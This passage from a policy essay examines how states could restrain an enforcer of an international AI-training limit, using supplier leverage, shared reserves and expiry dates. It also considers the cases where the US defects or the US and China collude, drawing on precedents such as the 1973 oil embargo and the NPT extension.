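If several states supply essential inputs, they can withhold them from an enforcer that breaks the rules. How well this works depends on whether the inputs can replace one another. Suppose three countries each have an independent 20% chance of being willing to cut off the enforcer. If each makes a different essential part, one refusal is enough, and the chance of a cut-off is about 49%. If all three make the same part, they must all refuse, and the chance is under 1%. Chip supply is closer to the first case. But each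 supplier could then abuse its position too, so there could be three more states to restrain.

Smaller states have used this kind of power against the US before. In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to it because it was supplying Israel in a war. Oil companies rerouted cargoes from other producers, so the US was not much shorter of oil than countries not under the embargo, though everyone paid far higher prices. The embargo pushed Washington into more active diplomacy, but the producers ended it in March 1974 without getting the Israeli withdrawal they had demanded from land occupied in 1967.

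An agreement can also share its benefits with every country that complies and let any country join. This limits the enforcer's ability to demand unrelated favours in return for access. The IAEA does this on a small scale in Kazakhstan, where it keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for members whose supplies have been cut off for political reasons. A state must be in good standing with inspectors to buy from it. An AI agreement could hold a reserve of computing power on the same terms.

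The reserve would need to be large to matter, and the fuel bank holds only enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Sharing also makes honest enforcement harder if officials are slow to cut off a member that has started to cheat, or if the member's engineers have already learned what they need. Open membership lets in governments that want to weaken the rules, and any one of them can do so if decisions need consensus.

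Expiry dates stop an enforcer from keeping emergency powers for ever. They also give other states a chance to bargain over renewal. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in exchange for a promised ban on nuclear tests. The US signed the test ban treaty the next year, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force. By agreeing to the indefinite extension, the non-nuclear states had already given up their best chance to press for the ban.

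A short term encourages a violator to wait for it to end, and requiring consensus to renew it gives each member a veto. An AI agreement could therefore make only the enforcer's special powers lapse unless members renewed them, and leave the limits on AI in place. The US shut down the WTO's appeals court by blocking new judges as the sitting judges' terms ended, so an AI agreement's judges should stay in office until they are replaced.

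### If the hegemon defects

Suppose the United States has been enforcing a limit on AI training, then secretly starts a run far above the limit, and the other members discover it. The table compares what each restraint would do in that case and in one where the US and China jointly exempt themselves.

| Restraint | The US defects | The US and China collude |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by many | Others may lawfully retaliate, if they dare | Members can refuse to approve penalties on outsiders |
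| Consent of two rivals | The US blocks any penalty | No protection, since both consent |
| Automatic penalties | A penalty is due at once, but others must apply it | The penalty is due, but the two strongest members ignore it |
| Inputs held by several states | Suppliers can slow the next project | Suppliers can resist, but face pressure from both |
| Shared benefits, open membership | Others keep any supplies outside American control | Others keep some access to AI |
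| Expiry dates | American enforcement powers eventually lapse | Members can refuse to renew the arrangement |

Only the suppliers could directly obstruct the American project, and most of them depend on the US for protection (see the earlier discussion of chip supplies). Combining their leverage with an automatic penalty would improve the odds of holding the US to the agreement. The Dutch government would not have to decide to confront Washington, and could say it was following a rule the US had signed. But an American president could still threaten to withdraw troops, and the rule would then work only if the Dutch were willing to take that risk.

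The EU's success over steel is the most encouraging precedent, but steel tariffs were worth little to the US compared with a decisive AI system. In the example used for Ikenberry's argument, a dominant state gained 5 a year by accepting limits. If breaking them brought a single gain of 50, that would equal ten years of those benefits, or more than ten if later benefits count for less. A restraint that works in an ordinary trade dispute may therefore fail when breaking the rules could win a state a decisive AI system.

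The other members could carry on without the US. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that if a new order emerges after major powers defect, middle powers, regional institutions, companies and networks of officials will have to build it. Some WTO members are already doing this on a small scale by using their own arbitration for appeals. This works for trade because two members can settle a dispute whatever the US does. But an AI limit without the US would not cover the largest source of danger, and its members would fall further behind each year they complied.

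### If the US and China collude

The two leading states could set the limit just above what they already have, exempt themselves on national security grounds, and punish anyone else who tried to catch up. Some of this would be useful, since an agreement is partly meant to keep dangerous systems from spreading. The superpowers cooperated against nuclear proliferation in much the same way. It would become abuse if the two states used their position to extract unrelated concessions or kept building the systems they forbid to others.

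Outsiders would be in a weaker position if the US and China defected together than if the US defected alone. A country that defied only one of them could turn to the other for chips, credit or diplomatic support, but if the two acted together it would have no strong protector. Requiring majority approval would let the other countries deny a penalty legal backing, but it would not stop the two from imposing it. Expiry dates would give the others regular chances to bargain, although if Gruber is right, many would renew a bad deal rather than lose access altogether.

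The arrangement might still break down from within. The US and China would each worry that the other was using the exceptions to get ahead, and each would have some reason to offer outsiders better terms in return for their support. The countries with essential inputs would then have the most bargaining power, unless they had already promised to supply both governments unconditionally.

No voting rule deals well with both violations by the US or China and collusion between them. A veto for each would shield them from punishment and make collusion easier, but they probably wouldn't join without one. A compromise would be to let them block military action but not inspections, published findings or the release of shared supplies to compliant members. Those measures wouldn't stop a determined great power, but they would make it harder for one to hide what it was doing or cut off countries that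 objected.
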